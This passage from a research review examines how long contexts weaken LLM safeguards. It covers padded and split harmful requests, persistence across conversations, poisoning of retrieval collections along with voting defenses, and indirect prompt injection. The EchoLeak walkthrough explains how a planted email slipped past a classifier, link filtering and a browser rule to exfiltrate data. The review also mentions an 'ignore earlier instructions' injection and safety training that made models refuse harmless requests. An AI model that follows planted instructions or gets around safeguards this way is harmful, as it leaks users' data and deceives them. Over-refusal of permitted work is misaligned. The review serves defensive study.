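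The rise in GPT-4.1 nano's refusals is not clearly a gain in safety either. The model was also failing at harmless tasks, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. A few refusals came only after the agent had used one or more tools. For example, an agent may run a harmful search and then refuse to post the result. These delayed refusals became relatively more common with longer padding, especially in Grok.

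The position and subject of the padding affected agents differently from the chatbots in the earlier experiments. Padding after the task helped attackers most in the tests on Llama and Qwen, but it hurt the agents' performance more than padding before the task did. GPT-4.1 nano also did better on harmful tasks when the padding was fiction than when it was Wikipedia articles related to the task. At these lengths, padding may confuse an agent too much for it to finish the attacker's task.

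Random tokens are a poor imitation of the web pages and program logs that fill a real agent's window, and the services hosting the models may have added their own filters. Still, the experiment shows that refusal rates alone can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. It also shows that losing ability on long inputs can give a model some protection, but developers are trying to prevent that loss because customers pay for models that can work with long inputs. In the newer tests described next, models had little trouble combining scattered information at 64,000 tokens, so lost ability would have protected them much less.

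### Tests on newer models

Most of the evidence so far comes from small models or ones their developers have since replaced. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It placed each of 100 harmful requests at a random position in text from unrelated books, followed by a neutral question about the inserted material. In other versions, it split each request into two to four fragments that the model had to combine to work out the aim.

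The table gives the percentage of responses that did not carry out the harmful request with no book text, 16,000 tokens of it, and 64,000 tokens. The figures for split requests are averages over three ways of splitting them.

| Model | Stated openly: 0 / 16,000 / 64,000 | Split up: 0 / 16,000 / 64,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 85 / 71 / 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 81 / 60 / 52 |
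| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 75 / 74 / 71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 / 96 / 96 | 35 / 15 / 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 / 72 / 55 | 27 / 5 / 6 |
| All 15 models | 100 / 96 / 95 | 55 / 43 / 42 |

For openly stated requests, harmless padding alone had almost no effect on most of these models. Gemini 3 Flash was a large exception. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had resisted relevant padding fairly well, so resistance evidently does not carry over from one version to the next.

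Splitting the request reduced safety far more than adding length did. Even without padding, splitting lowered the average safe rate from 100% to 55%. Padding lowered it by another 13 percentage points, nearly all within the first 16,000 tokens. Between 16,000 and 64,000 tokens, the average barely changed, and GPT-5.2 partly recovered. One Qwen model was safer with 64,000 tokens of padding than with none. These results don't support a simple rule that each added token weakens refusals, but 64,000 tokens is only about 6% of the context windows now standard.

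Fu and colleagues also gave GPT-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, harmless aims split up in the same way as the harmful requests. It reconstructed 95% to 100% of them at every length, yet at 64,000 tokens it gave unsafe responses to about half of the split harmful requests. Poor comprehension alone therefore does not explain the results. The position of the fragments made little difference, so the "lost in the middle" effect explains little here. The scoring may also make the models look somewhat safer than they are, because the study counted only responses with the highest harm score as unsafe and counted partial help and misunderstandings as safe.

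Models were safer when they reasoned more before answering, but with padding they needed more reasoning to be equally safe. With no padding, the larger GPT-oss-120b was safe on 72% of split requests at its low reasoning setting and 92% at its high one. With 64,000 tokens of padding, the figures were 12% and 63%, so the model was less safe at the high setting with padding than at the low setting without it. The smaller model wrote about 12 times as much reasoning text at the high setting as at the low one. A defender who relies on reasoning therefore needs more computation for long inputs and still gets less protection, while an attacker can easily add book text as padding.

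Extra safety training also led to more refusals of harmless requests. Two published methods raised a small reasoning model's safe rate on split requests from 34% to 55% and 82%, but they raised its refusal rate on harmless requests from under 2% to 36% and 41%, which few customers would accept.

### Persistence in long conversations

A conversation gets longer without any padding, and the model's earlier answers stay in the context window. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open models with two harmful requests, one for specialized medical advice and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request. Llama Guard 4, a guard model, labeled every reply safe or unsafe.

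They measured depth by counting messages after the opening request, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first. For the shorter conversations, they generated two alternatives for every message, followed every branch, and repeated this with ten random seeds. Following every branch would be impossible at depth 101, so there they sampled 2,500 conversations for each model and request.

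| Model and request | First reply | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b, medical | 90% safe | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-oss-20b, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

In every case, the safe rate fell by 39 to 57 percentage points by the sixth reply and by only another 16 to 23 over the next 45. If length were the main cause, more of the drop would probably have come later, when the conversation was many times longer.

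Salmani and Lewis do not claim to have isolated the effect of length. They propose that earlier concessions stay in the history and make further ones more likely, because the model tends to continue in the same direction. As evidence, they note that the guard model labeled the simulated user's messages less harmful over time, while the replies kept getting worse. This evidence is suggestive at best. A message that looks harmless may still pursue the original aim, and the guard model's judgments may have shifted as the surrounding conversation became more hostile. The study used only two requests and one automated judge, so its percentages could also be far off for other subjects.

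In an older, more direct test of concessions, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (*Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, 2025) attacked 15 models from 2023 and 2024, then asked each one unrelated harmful questions in the same conversation. On average, the models gave harmful answers to another 9% to 12% of the questions that way, after those questions had failed as openers under the same attack. But each question came up about ten times as a follow-up, so some of the gain may come from repeated attempts.

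Persistence also works in short conversations. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, on 500 scripted conversations of three questions each. The user describes a serious illness, says they plan to treat it without a doctor and asks for medication advice. The user then asks for the same information twice more in other ways, for instance as a hypothetical or out of educational interest. The share of unsafe answers rose from 26.4% on the first question to 63.0% on the second, then fell to 53.1% on the third. GPT-4o labeled the answers and agreed with two physicians on 94.3% of a sample.

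Of the conversations that began with a fully safe answer, 61.4% later included an unsafe one. Grok 4.3 had the lowest rate, at 24.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 96.2%. The attacker sent two more short messages and did not need a long context window. Jamil and Schmitt capped answers at 2,000 tokens where they could, so the third question usually came after no more than about 4,000 tokens of earlier answers, roughly the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo's entire window in 2023. They also switched off extended reasoning where possible, which may have made the models look worse. The follow-ups differ in wording as well as in order, so some of the rise may come from their phrasing rather than from persistence.

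### OpenAI's changes to long conversations

The same weakness can affect people who are not attacking the model. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), published after people had used ChatGPT in acute crises, acknowledged that safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards.

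Two months later, OpenAI had a new version of GPT-5 and a new test of long conversations, chosen because models were likely to fail on them. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in longer conversations. That is much better than the open models did under a persistent user, but the tests are too different to compare directly. OpenAI designed and scored its own test, and the conversations were about suicide and self-harm, the subject the company had been working on hardest.

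OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported further gains in May. In long single conversations, safe responses rose by 50% when the danger was suicide or self-harm, and by 16% when the user might hurt someone else. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so these figures don't show how many failures remain.

The May update also added safety summaries. A separate model writes short factual notes about worrying parts of earlier conversations, and ChatGPT consults them for a limited time if a serious concern arises, so warning signs can carry over into a new chat. The notes let ChatGPT take account of a long history without rereading all of it, but the model that writes them still has to recognize what to include. Testers had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the notes, so the burden on other users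 appears small. The system covers only self-harm and harm to others so far. OpenAI has said it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, where deliberate attackers are more likely.

Agents that work for hours have a related problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember kept them following instructions for longer. The report gives no figures, and the finding concerns instructions in general rather than refusals. But it supports the idea that some long-input failures come from training on short examples, and that developers can correct these failures by training on longer, more expensive ones.

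## Poisoned documents in retrieval systems

In the attacks described so far, the user supplies the harmful text. Retrieval-augmented generation lets strangers supply it too. Anyone who can edit a wiki, publish a web page or upload a file to a shared drive may be able to add text to the collection the system searches. In a poisoning attack, an outsider plants documents that make the system give a false answer to a chosen question. The planted text only has to state a falsehood, unlike the hidden instructions discussed in the next section, which give the model commands.

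A retrieval system's input can grow because the collection gets larger or because the software passes more of it to the model. A larger collection barely changes the effort an attack requires, but passing more passages to the model can increase it, by an amount that depends on what the extra passages contain.

### From question to answer

Before anyone asks a question, the software splits the collection into passages of, for example, 100 words each. An embedding model then computes one list of numbers, called an embedding, for each passage instead of for each token. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings.

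When a user asks a question, the embedding model converts the question too. The retriever, the part of the software that does the searching, then scores every passage by its similarity to the question. A common measure is cosine similarity:

similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Here q and p are the embeddings of the question and the passage, q · p is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |q| and |p| are their lengths as vectors. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The retriever ranks the passages by score and gives the k highest (the top-k) to the language model along with the question. The model writes its answer without access to the rest of the collection. In most of the experiments below, k is 5 or 10.

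### The two conditions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) derives two conditions that a poisoned text must meet. The retriever must rank the text among the top k, and the text must then lead the model to the attacker's answer. The team wrote a separate part of the text to meet each condition.

One part is a passage of about 30 words that presents the false answer as fact. A language model writes the passage, and the attacker tests it by asking the question with only that passage as context. If the test fails, the passage is rewritten. This process took fewer than three requests per text on average. The other part makes the text resemble the question. An attacker who can't inspect the retriever copies the question itself. One who can inspect it can search for words that score higher, but this improved the results little.

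Neither the question nor the false passage is reliable alone. On Natural Questions, a public question set, the retriever always returned copies of the bare question, but they produced the false answer only 3% of the time. When the copies contained the false passage without the question, the retriever returned only about half of them, so the attack succeeded 69% of the time.

In the main experiment, the team chose 100 questions from each of three public sets and added five poisoned texts per question to collections of millions. They then repeated the test with a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. These are the success rates for Google's PaLM 2 with k = 5:

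| Questions from | Size of original collection | Success there | Success among 21 million passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 97% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 99% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | 91% | 94% |

Across all eight models in the main experiment, the attack succeeded at least 88% of the time. But the five poisoned texts nearly always filled all five places in the retrieved results, so the model had almost nothing else to read. The experiment therefore barely tested how well models weigh conflicting evidence. The attack succeeded less often, 52% to 72% of the time, against an agent that could search several times before answering.

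### One document, or several mild ones

Later attacks need fewer documents or less obvious ones. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents *CorruptRAG*, which for each question plants a single text describing the correct answer as outdated. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) expand this into a story that acknowledges the accepted answer, invents events that overturned it, and attributes the new answer to several authorities. A language model drafts the document and revises it if a test model doesn't adopt the false answer.

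Across three question sets and four small models, one such document succeeded 61% to 91% of the time. On Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B, the rate was 88%, compared with 32% for a single text in the 2024 style. An attacker can therefore use one more persuasive document in place of several crude ones.

It is unclear how much better the new attack is than other single-document attacks. In a second run with the same listed settings, its success rate on Natural Questions was 71%, below the 83% that the best older method had reached in the main comparison, though the two runs may have used different questions. The collections were also tiny. For Natural Questions, the retriever searched 115 to 127 clean passages and 100 poisoned ones, so nearly half of the top five results were poisoned. Many of these had been written for other questions and took places that clean passages would have held in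 a real collection.

*Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, 2026) describes an attack that spreads one false claim across five mild documents. By default, about 80% of each document is harmless text on the question's topic. One document might stress details that make the false answer plausible, another might blur the difference between the true and false answers, and a third might assume the false answer is correct. The attack relies on the model reading several of them together.

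Pereira and colleagues report that their detection score classed most of the material in this attack as normal, while it flagged much more of an earlier, more direct attack. This seems to support checking documents in combination, since each one looks almost harmless alone. But the score, which they designed themselves, gives the most weight to open statements of the false answer, and the mild documents mostly avoid these. The result therefore doesn't show whether a good fact-checker, reading the documents one at a time, would miss them too.

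### Larger collections

Clean passages keep a poisoned text out of the top k results only if at least k of them score higher. Suppose three passages in a collection of a million score higher than the poisoned text. It ranks fourth, so a system that retrieves the top five will include it. In a collection ten times larger with the same mix of subjects, about 30 passages would score higher, and the text would drop out. But if the text contains the exact question, hardly any passage scores higher at either size, so a larger collection makes almost no difference.

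The results of Zou and colleagues fit this explanation. For Natural Questions, the Wikipedia collection was about eight times the size of the original, yet attack success fell by only two percentage points. Attack success rose slightly for the other two question sets. The collections also differed in content, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

Lu and colleagues controlled for this by building HotpotQA collections of 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 documents. Each contained the documents relevant to the target questions and random others. Their attack's success changed less with collection size than that of the simpler version of *CorruptRAG*. They ran each test once and published the results only as a graph. Even the largest collection held less than 2% of HotpotQA's 5.2 million documents, so it left out most of the near matches that could outrank a poisoned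 document. The experiment supports the claim about collection size, but the older comparison covers much larger collections.

The claim fails when the poisoned text matches the question poorly. When the question was not copied into them, the 2024 team's false passages made up 48% of the top five results on Natural Questions and 36% on MS-MARCO, but 99% on HotpotQA. HotpotQA has a larger collection than Natural Questions, so the number of close matches evidently matters more than the collection's total size.

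It also fails when the new documents are relevant to the question. Pereira and colleagues added a second, clean copy of the whole collection, which duplicated every passage that supported the correct answer. Attack success fell by 8.4 percentage points on average. When they poisoned the second copy too, attack success rose by 11 points, which more than offset the earlier drop.

An attacker may not know exactly what users will ask. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) measured how much of the question the attacker needs to know, using two scientific and medical collections of 5,183 and 3,633 documents. The main retriever combined word matching with a measure of meaning. One document containing the full question reached the top ten results for 100% of questions in the first collection and 89% in the second.

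They then gave the attacker only some of the question's words. For long questions in the first collection, the attacker used five documents containing two randomly chosen words from the question, about a fifth of its significant words. At least one of these documents reached the top ten 39.5% of the time, rising to 89.5% with four words. An attacker may therefore need only a rough idea of what people will ask to get a poisoned document retrieved. The study did not generate answers, so it covers only the first of the two conditions, and its collections are too small to test the effect of size.

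An attacker needs more poisoned texts to corrupt the answers to more questions. In the 2024 experiments, poisoned texts reached the top five results for only 0.3% of questions they were not written for, and changed none of the answers. Corrupting the answers to a thousand unrelated questions would take about a thousand times as many texts as corrupting one, whatever the size of the collection.

### Larger k

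If a retriever returns k texts, including all N that an attacker planted, the planted texts make up N/k of the total. Raising k from 5 to 50 cuts the share of five planted texts from 100% to 10%. To keep the same share, the attacker has to plant texts in proportion to k.

But success does not fall in proportion to the share. Zou and colleagues put between one and five poisoned texts in a top five and measured how often PaLM 2 gave the false answer:

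| Poisoned texts among five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

An attack with one poisoned text among four clean ones succeeded about half the time. The model often followed the one passage that repeated the question and answered it directly, rather than the majority.

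Retrieving 50 passages instead of 5 diluted the five poisoned texts, but the attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions, down from 99%. Planting more poisoned texts raised the success rate again.

Other experiments found even less dilution. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, also used five poisoned texts, k = 50 and the same retriever, but generated the answers with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack succeeded on 67% of Natural Questions, 87% of HotpotQA and 64% of MS-MARCO questions. The HotpotQA figure is more than twice the earlier one. The model and probably the collection differed, so no single dilution rate holds for all systems.

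The quality of the added passages may explain part of the gap. On Natural Questions, even without an attack, the top five passages in the newer experiment included only 18% of the relevant ones. Lower-ranked passages tend to be even less useful. If 45 clean passages contain nothing about the answer, they make the prompt longer without contradicting the five poisoned ones.

When k is smaller than the number of poisoned texts, raising it can help the attacker. In the tests with five mild documents, raising k from 2 to 5 increased attack success by 7.6 percentage points on average, because more of the documents reached the model. Pereira and colleagues didn't test k above 5, so their results don't show whether clean passages would eventually dilute the claim.

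These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024 or fairly small newer ones. The best models of late 2026 may judge conflicting passages better, though a model can't recognize a well-written falsehood if it has no other information on the subject.

### Filtering the passages

Zou and colleagues tested several simple ways to keep poisoned passages from reaching the model. Removing exact duplicates had no effect, because each poisoned text was worded differently. Filtering out unnatural language flagged too many clean passages, because the poisoned ones were written by a capable language model and also read naturally. Rewording the user's question before the search lowered the attack's success rate only from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions.

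Bin Munir and colleagues combined three checks on retrieved passages. The first re-embeds them with a different model, sorts them into clusters and keeps the largest. The second removes passages that begin with a close copy of the question. The third uses a language model to check whether each passage contradicts the model's existing knowledge. The first two took about 12 milliseconds per question and lowered attack success on Natural Questions from 67% to 3%.

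An attacker who knew about the checks could easily evade the second one by rewording the copied question, which raised the attack success rate to 32%. Adding the third check lowered it to 15% but took another 16 to 19 seconds per question. The attacker's small change therefore made the defender's delay more than a thousand times as long, and more attacks still succeeded than before the change. The third check also depends on what the model already knows, but people use retrieval largely for facts the model lacks.

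Sung and colleagues tested a rule that rejects any document containing too many of the question's words. A threshold of 95% blocked documents that repeated the full question. Lower thresholds can catch partial copies, but they also remove relevant documents, which naturally use the same words as the question.

### Answering separately, then voting

Another defense limits how much each poisoned passage that gets through can affect the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, which has the model answer the question from each passage alone and then combines the answers. For a multiple-choice question, it takes a vote and ignores any answer of "I don't know".

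If every clean passage supports the correct answer, the attacker needs a majority:

| Passages (k) | Poisoned passages needed | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 21 | 11 | 21 |
| 101 | 51 | 101 |

To win a vote over k passages, the attacker needs ⌊k/2⌋ + 1 of them (k/2 rounded down, plus one), and the defender makes k calls, one per passage. Both numbers grow in proportion to k. The defender does not have to check pairs or larger groups of passages, because passages that the model never reads together can't influence each other's answers. For example, voting over 21 passages takes 21 calls, even though those passages form about two million possible groups.

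The calls are also short. If the instructions and question take p tokens and each of k passages takes L, one combined prompt contains p + kL tokens, while the separate prompts contain k(p + L) in total. As k grows, the separate total approaches 1 + p/L times the combined one. If the instructions and question together are as long as a passage, the model never reads more than twice as many tokens with separate calls, although it also has to write k answers. With ten passages, Xiang and colleagues measured delays 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as those of an ordinary system, far less than tenfold.

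Voting also allows a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the attacker can insert up to k′ passages, which push the lowest-ranked clean ones out of the top-k. The model answers separately from each of the k − k′ clean passages that remain, and the tester counts the votes. If the correct answer leads the runner-up by more than k′ votes, k′ poisoned passages cannot change the result, whatever they contain and however much the attacker knows about the defense. This is much stronger evidence than a low success rate against known attacks.

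With one poisoned passage among ten, this guarantee covered 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions on two small models. Without an attack, accuracy stayed close to the undefended system's.

Open questions are harder because correct answers can be worded differently. For these, RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each separate answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and drops the rare ones. The model then answers using only the remaining keywords. A second method adds up the probabilities that the separate calls give to each possible next token. No passage can add more than 1 to a token's total, which again limits its influence. On short-answer questions, the guarantee covered only 26% to 38% of cases. In tests, however, actual attacks succeeded at most 15% of the time, compared with 37% to 97% against the undefended system.

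In the proof for the keyword method, the number of cases to check grows combinatorially. An attacker who controls a few passages can decide whether keywords with middling counts are kept or dropped, so the tester must try every subset of those keywords. Fifteen keywords have 32,768 subsets, and when there are more than fifteen, the team stops checking and records no guarantee. This extra computation is needed only to evaluate the system, so it doesn't slow down answers to users.

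### What one long context gives up

An ordinary retrieval system puts all the passages in one prompt. This lets the model compare them, detect contradictions and combine facts, but it also lets each passage affect how the model interprets the others. Nothing limits the influence of a single passage, so this kind of guarantee is impossible. In Xiang and colleagues' framework, this is the extreme case in which all passages form one group, and a single poisoned passage is enough to corrupt it.

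An intermediate setting, with passages in groups of three, eliminated a seven-point accuracy loss that one version of RobustRAG had on short-answer questions, but it weakened the guarantee. Ten passages form only four such groups, so poisoned passages in two groups can tie the vote.

Google suggests that developers put all the relevant material in a large context window. This widens the attack surface further, because the attacker no longer has to get poisoned text past a retriever. A million-token window can hold 6,000 to 8,000 passages of 100 words. The clean passages may dilute the poisoned text, but the evidence is too mixed for developers to rely on this.

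Answering from each passage separately works badly when no single passage contains the answer. To find out where a film's director was born, a system may need one passage that names the director and another that gives the birthplace. When Bin Munir and colleagues tried a simplified version of RobustRAG on HotpotQA, which consists of such questions, attack success fell to 1%, but accuracy fell to 5%. They had chosen an aggressive setting, so this is close to a worst case. Xiang and colleagues suggest breaking these questions into simpler ones and voting on the answer to each, but had not yet tested this.

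### When clean passages are silent or disagree

The requirement of 11 poisoned passages out of 21 assumes that all the clean passages support the correct answer. In practice, many don't mention it. If six of the 21 support the correct answer and the other 15 give no answer, an attacker who replaces seven of those 15 wins the vote seven to six. Retrieving more passages doesn't help if they give no answer either.

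An attacker needs even fewer poisoned passages when the retrieved passages already disagree. Suppose eight passages support the correct answer, five give an outdated one and eight don't address the question. Replacing four of those last eight with passages that support the outdated answer puts it ahead, nine to eight.

Xiang and colleagues measured the same limit. With one poisoned passage, the guarantee covered more questions as they raised the number of retrieved passages (k) from 2 to 20, but the gains shrank after about ten. When five of ten passages were poisoned, it covered none.

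The guarantee also depends on the assumed limit k′, which the voting doesn't enforce. An attacker who can publish one page can often publish several, and a site that copies other pages may repeat a poisoned passage without the attacker's help. Calculating the guarantee requires clean passages and the correct answer, so the percentages describe only test sets, and an operator can't check whether the guarantee holds for a live question.

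### Voting on groups of passages

Newer work tries to avoid the repeated model calls. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does the voting on embeddings before the model answers. It forms every possible group of n passages from the k retrieved and represents each group by joining its passages' embeddings. It then looks for the group at the center of the smallest ball that contains more than half of the groups. Finally, it averages the embeddings in that group, giving more weight to passages closer to the question, and passes the result to the model.

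The guarantee requires more than half of the groups to be free of poison. If ε of the k passages are poisoned, the condition is

C(k − ε, n) > ½ · C(k, n)

where C(k, n) is the number of ways to choose n passages from k. For 21 passages, it gives these results:

| Passages per group (n) | Number of groups | Poisoned passages that break the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 11 |
| 2 | 210 | 6 |
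| 3 | 1,330 | 5 |
| 10 | 352,716 | 2 |

Larger groups mean more work for the defender. They also make the attack easier, because one poisoned passage contaminates every group it belongs to. Comparing the groups means comparing lists of numbers, which takes much less computation than calling a language model, and Tan and colleagues propose sampling the groups when there are too many. But the number of groups still grows combinatorially when a defender considers passages in combination, a problem avoided by answering from each passage separately.

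On MS-MARCO, with 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned, the method kept attack success at 1% and accuracy at 71%. Its guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's because it limits how far poisoned passages can move the averaged embedding but doesn't certify that the answer stays correct. A small shift could still change a name or a date. In the practical version, the limit is an angle equal to three times the radius of a ball. No two embeddings can be more than 180 degrees apart, so a radius of 60 degrees or more guarantees nothing. The paper also first says that clean and poisoned passages need not be clearly separated in the embedding space, but later relies on such a separation to argue that the chosen center lies among the clean groups.

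## Hidden instructions in the material agents read

A poisoned document in a retrieval system can make a model give a wrong answer. An agent also acts on what it reads, by sending mail, running commands or approving payments, so an attacker may gain more by planting instructions than false information. Planting instructions this way is called indirect prompt injection. One well-prepared text can work among a hundred harmless ones, though some newer models resist such attacks much better than their predecessors. Few experiments have tested whether this resistance holds as an agent reads more sources.

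### From one email to a data leak

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's mail and files. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that the attacker sent an employee one email, and the employee did not have to click on anything.

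1. The email sat in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot's retrieval software then placed the email in the context window, along with the company's internal information.
2. Microsoft used a classifier to catch injected instructions. The attacker got past it by wording the instructions as a normal business request to the human recipient.
3. Copilot followed the instructions and put sensitive details from its context into the web address of a link in its answer. Microsoft's software removed outside links from answers, but it missed one of the two common ways of writing them.
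4. A link leaks data only if someone clicks on it, so the attacker had Copilot write an image address instead. The employee's software fetches images automatically, and the request for the image carried the data.
5. A browser rule blocked images from unapproved sites. But a Microsoft Teams service was on the approved list and would fetch any address it received, so the request reached the attacker's server through Teams.

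The email also contained an instruction to Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim published the research in June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers.

The EchoLeak attacker had to get past three safeguards in a row (the classifier, the link removal and the browser rule), and fixing any one of them would have stopped this version of the attack. EchoLeak therefore only partly fits the saying that an attacker needs just one opening. But the attacker has to do this work only once and can then target each additional victim with one email, while the defender faces a continuing burden. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside mail out of Copilot's context in some situations, which also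 makes Copilot less useful.

Attackers can also plant instructions in code comments, configuration files, product reviews and advertisements. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested agents against all four in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* In one scenario, a coding agent is asked to fix a bug, and the planted text directs it to add a backdoor. A dishonest developer can also write a tool description that gets the wrong tool selected, because agents read these descriptions when choosing among tools.

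### Planted text that stays in memory

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), published in The Next Web, reviews attacks on agents that four research teams released within about ten days in July 2026. In one attack, the company Manifold Security showed that any other extension in a user's browser could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Claude's extension starts one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check that a person had made the click, so another extension could fake the click with six lines of code. If the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, it read the data silently.

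That attack needs no planted text, so training a model to ignore injected instructions would not address it. The software around an agent is part of its attack surface too.

Another of the July attacks used poisoned memory. Some agents save notes between sessions and retrieve the ones that seem relevant to a new task. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (August 2026) describes a warning from the security company Forcepoint that an agent can read hidden text on a web page, store it as a lasting fact, and retrieve and trust it weeks later in an unrelated task. A filter that checks only the pages open during the later task would miss the attack, because the planted text comes from the agent's own notes.

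Memory also makes the attacker's job harder in one respect. *InjecMEM* (2026) explains that an attacker can't predict what will surround a poisoned entry when the agent retrieves it. The entry may appear deep in a long prompt, where it has less influence, and prompts grow as the store of memories grows. To compensate, the attacker in *InjecMEM* does extra work in advance, searching for a command that works across many contexts, positions and prompt lengths.

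### One hostile source among a hundred

An attacker who controls a single segment of the input, such as one review, article or search result, also doesn't know where it will appear. Simple injections often assume that the planted text comes last, just before the model answers. *ObliInjection* (Wang, Jia and Gong, 2025) describes an attack designed to work without knowing the segment's position.

The attacker first has a language model write stand-ins for the other segments, since the real ones may be unavailable. The attacker then looks for a hostile segment x that minimizes this quantity:

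L(x) = average of −log P(r | instruction, segments in random order, including x)

Here r is the sentence the attacker wants the model to produce, and P is the probability the model gives it. The average covers many random selections and orders of the stand-ins, so a low value means the attack should work wherever x appears.

The search changes a few tokens at a time. It uses the model's gradients, which estimate how each change would affect L, to choose replacements to test. It keeps the five best versions and averages their scores over successive rounds so that one lucky ordering doesn't determine the result. After 200 rounds, it picks the version that succeeds most often on new stand-ins.

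The table gives average attack success rates on seven open models with one hostile segment. The simple attack is text that says the task is complete and tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions.

| Material | Segments | Simple attack | Optimized attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 6 | 22.2% | 98.7% |
| Wikipedia passages | 10 | 26.9% | 99.6% |
| Product reviews | 100 | 5.9% | 99.0% |

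The simple attack did worst among 100 reviews, possibly because the other reviews diluted it, though the three tasks also differ in other ways. The optimized attack worked almost every time in all three tasks. For the reviews, the team optimized the text among only 10 segments and then used it among 100, so a tenfold increase in segments required no extra preparation. The optimization took less than four hours on one A100, a data-center chip, for all but the largest model. A text optimized on ten products also worked 97.1% of the time on the other 90.

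The test increased the number of sources more than the length of the input, since a hundred reviews averaging 40 tokens each came to only about 4,000 tokens. The attacker also only had to make the model produce a sentence such as "The product is useless!", and the team counted any answer containing the keyword as a success. Getting an agent to make a particular tool call could be harder.

Closed models took more effort because the attacker can't compute their gradients. A text optimized on five open models succeeded only 24% of the time on GPT-4o. The rate rose to 95.2% when Wang and colleagues also used the token probabilities that OpenAI's interface returned, which took 120,000 queries. The resulting text also worked 87.3% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models are now several generations old.

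One tested defense removes a random segment, has the model answer, repeats this 50 times and compares the answers. The attack still succeeded 99.3% of the time. With 100 segments, the hostile one remains in the input in 99% of the runs, so this defense weakens as sources are added. Answering from each source separately, as RobustRAG does, would limit the hostile review to one vote in a hundred, but summaries are harder to vote on than multiple-choice answers.

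An attacker who controls several sources can also split an attack among them. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes attacks in which an agent encounters complementary pieces in different inputs, sometimes in successive interactions, and combines them during its ordinary work. To detect these attacks, the defender may have to connect information across sources and remember earlier interactions. The combinatorial claim refers to this situation. But getting an agent to read and combine several texts is harder than getting it to read one.

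### Longer documents and a trained defense

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested injections in single long documents. The documents were papers submitted for review, resumes, proposed code changes and email threads, ranging from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The attacker wanted, for example, a high score for the paper or approval for the code change.

One of the defenses was Meta SecAlign 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to ignore injected instructions. Attacks on it succeeded in 0% to 1% of cases on three older benchmarks, whose inputs are typically tens to hundreds of tokens long, but in 78% of cases on the long documents.

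Length does not account for all of that gap. The tasks also differ, and the attack appears to differ too. The paper states that the comparison used the same attack throughout, but the figures for long documents match those for a stronger attack, in which the planted text is disguised as a message from an authority, such as a conference's organizers. Liu and colleagues write in their discussion of limitations that adding harmless text did have an effect in a controlled test, but they can't say whether the cause was dilution or the position of the instructions.

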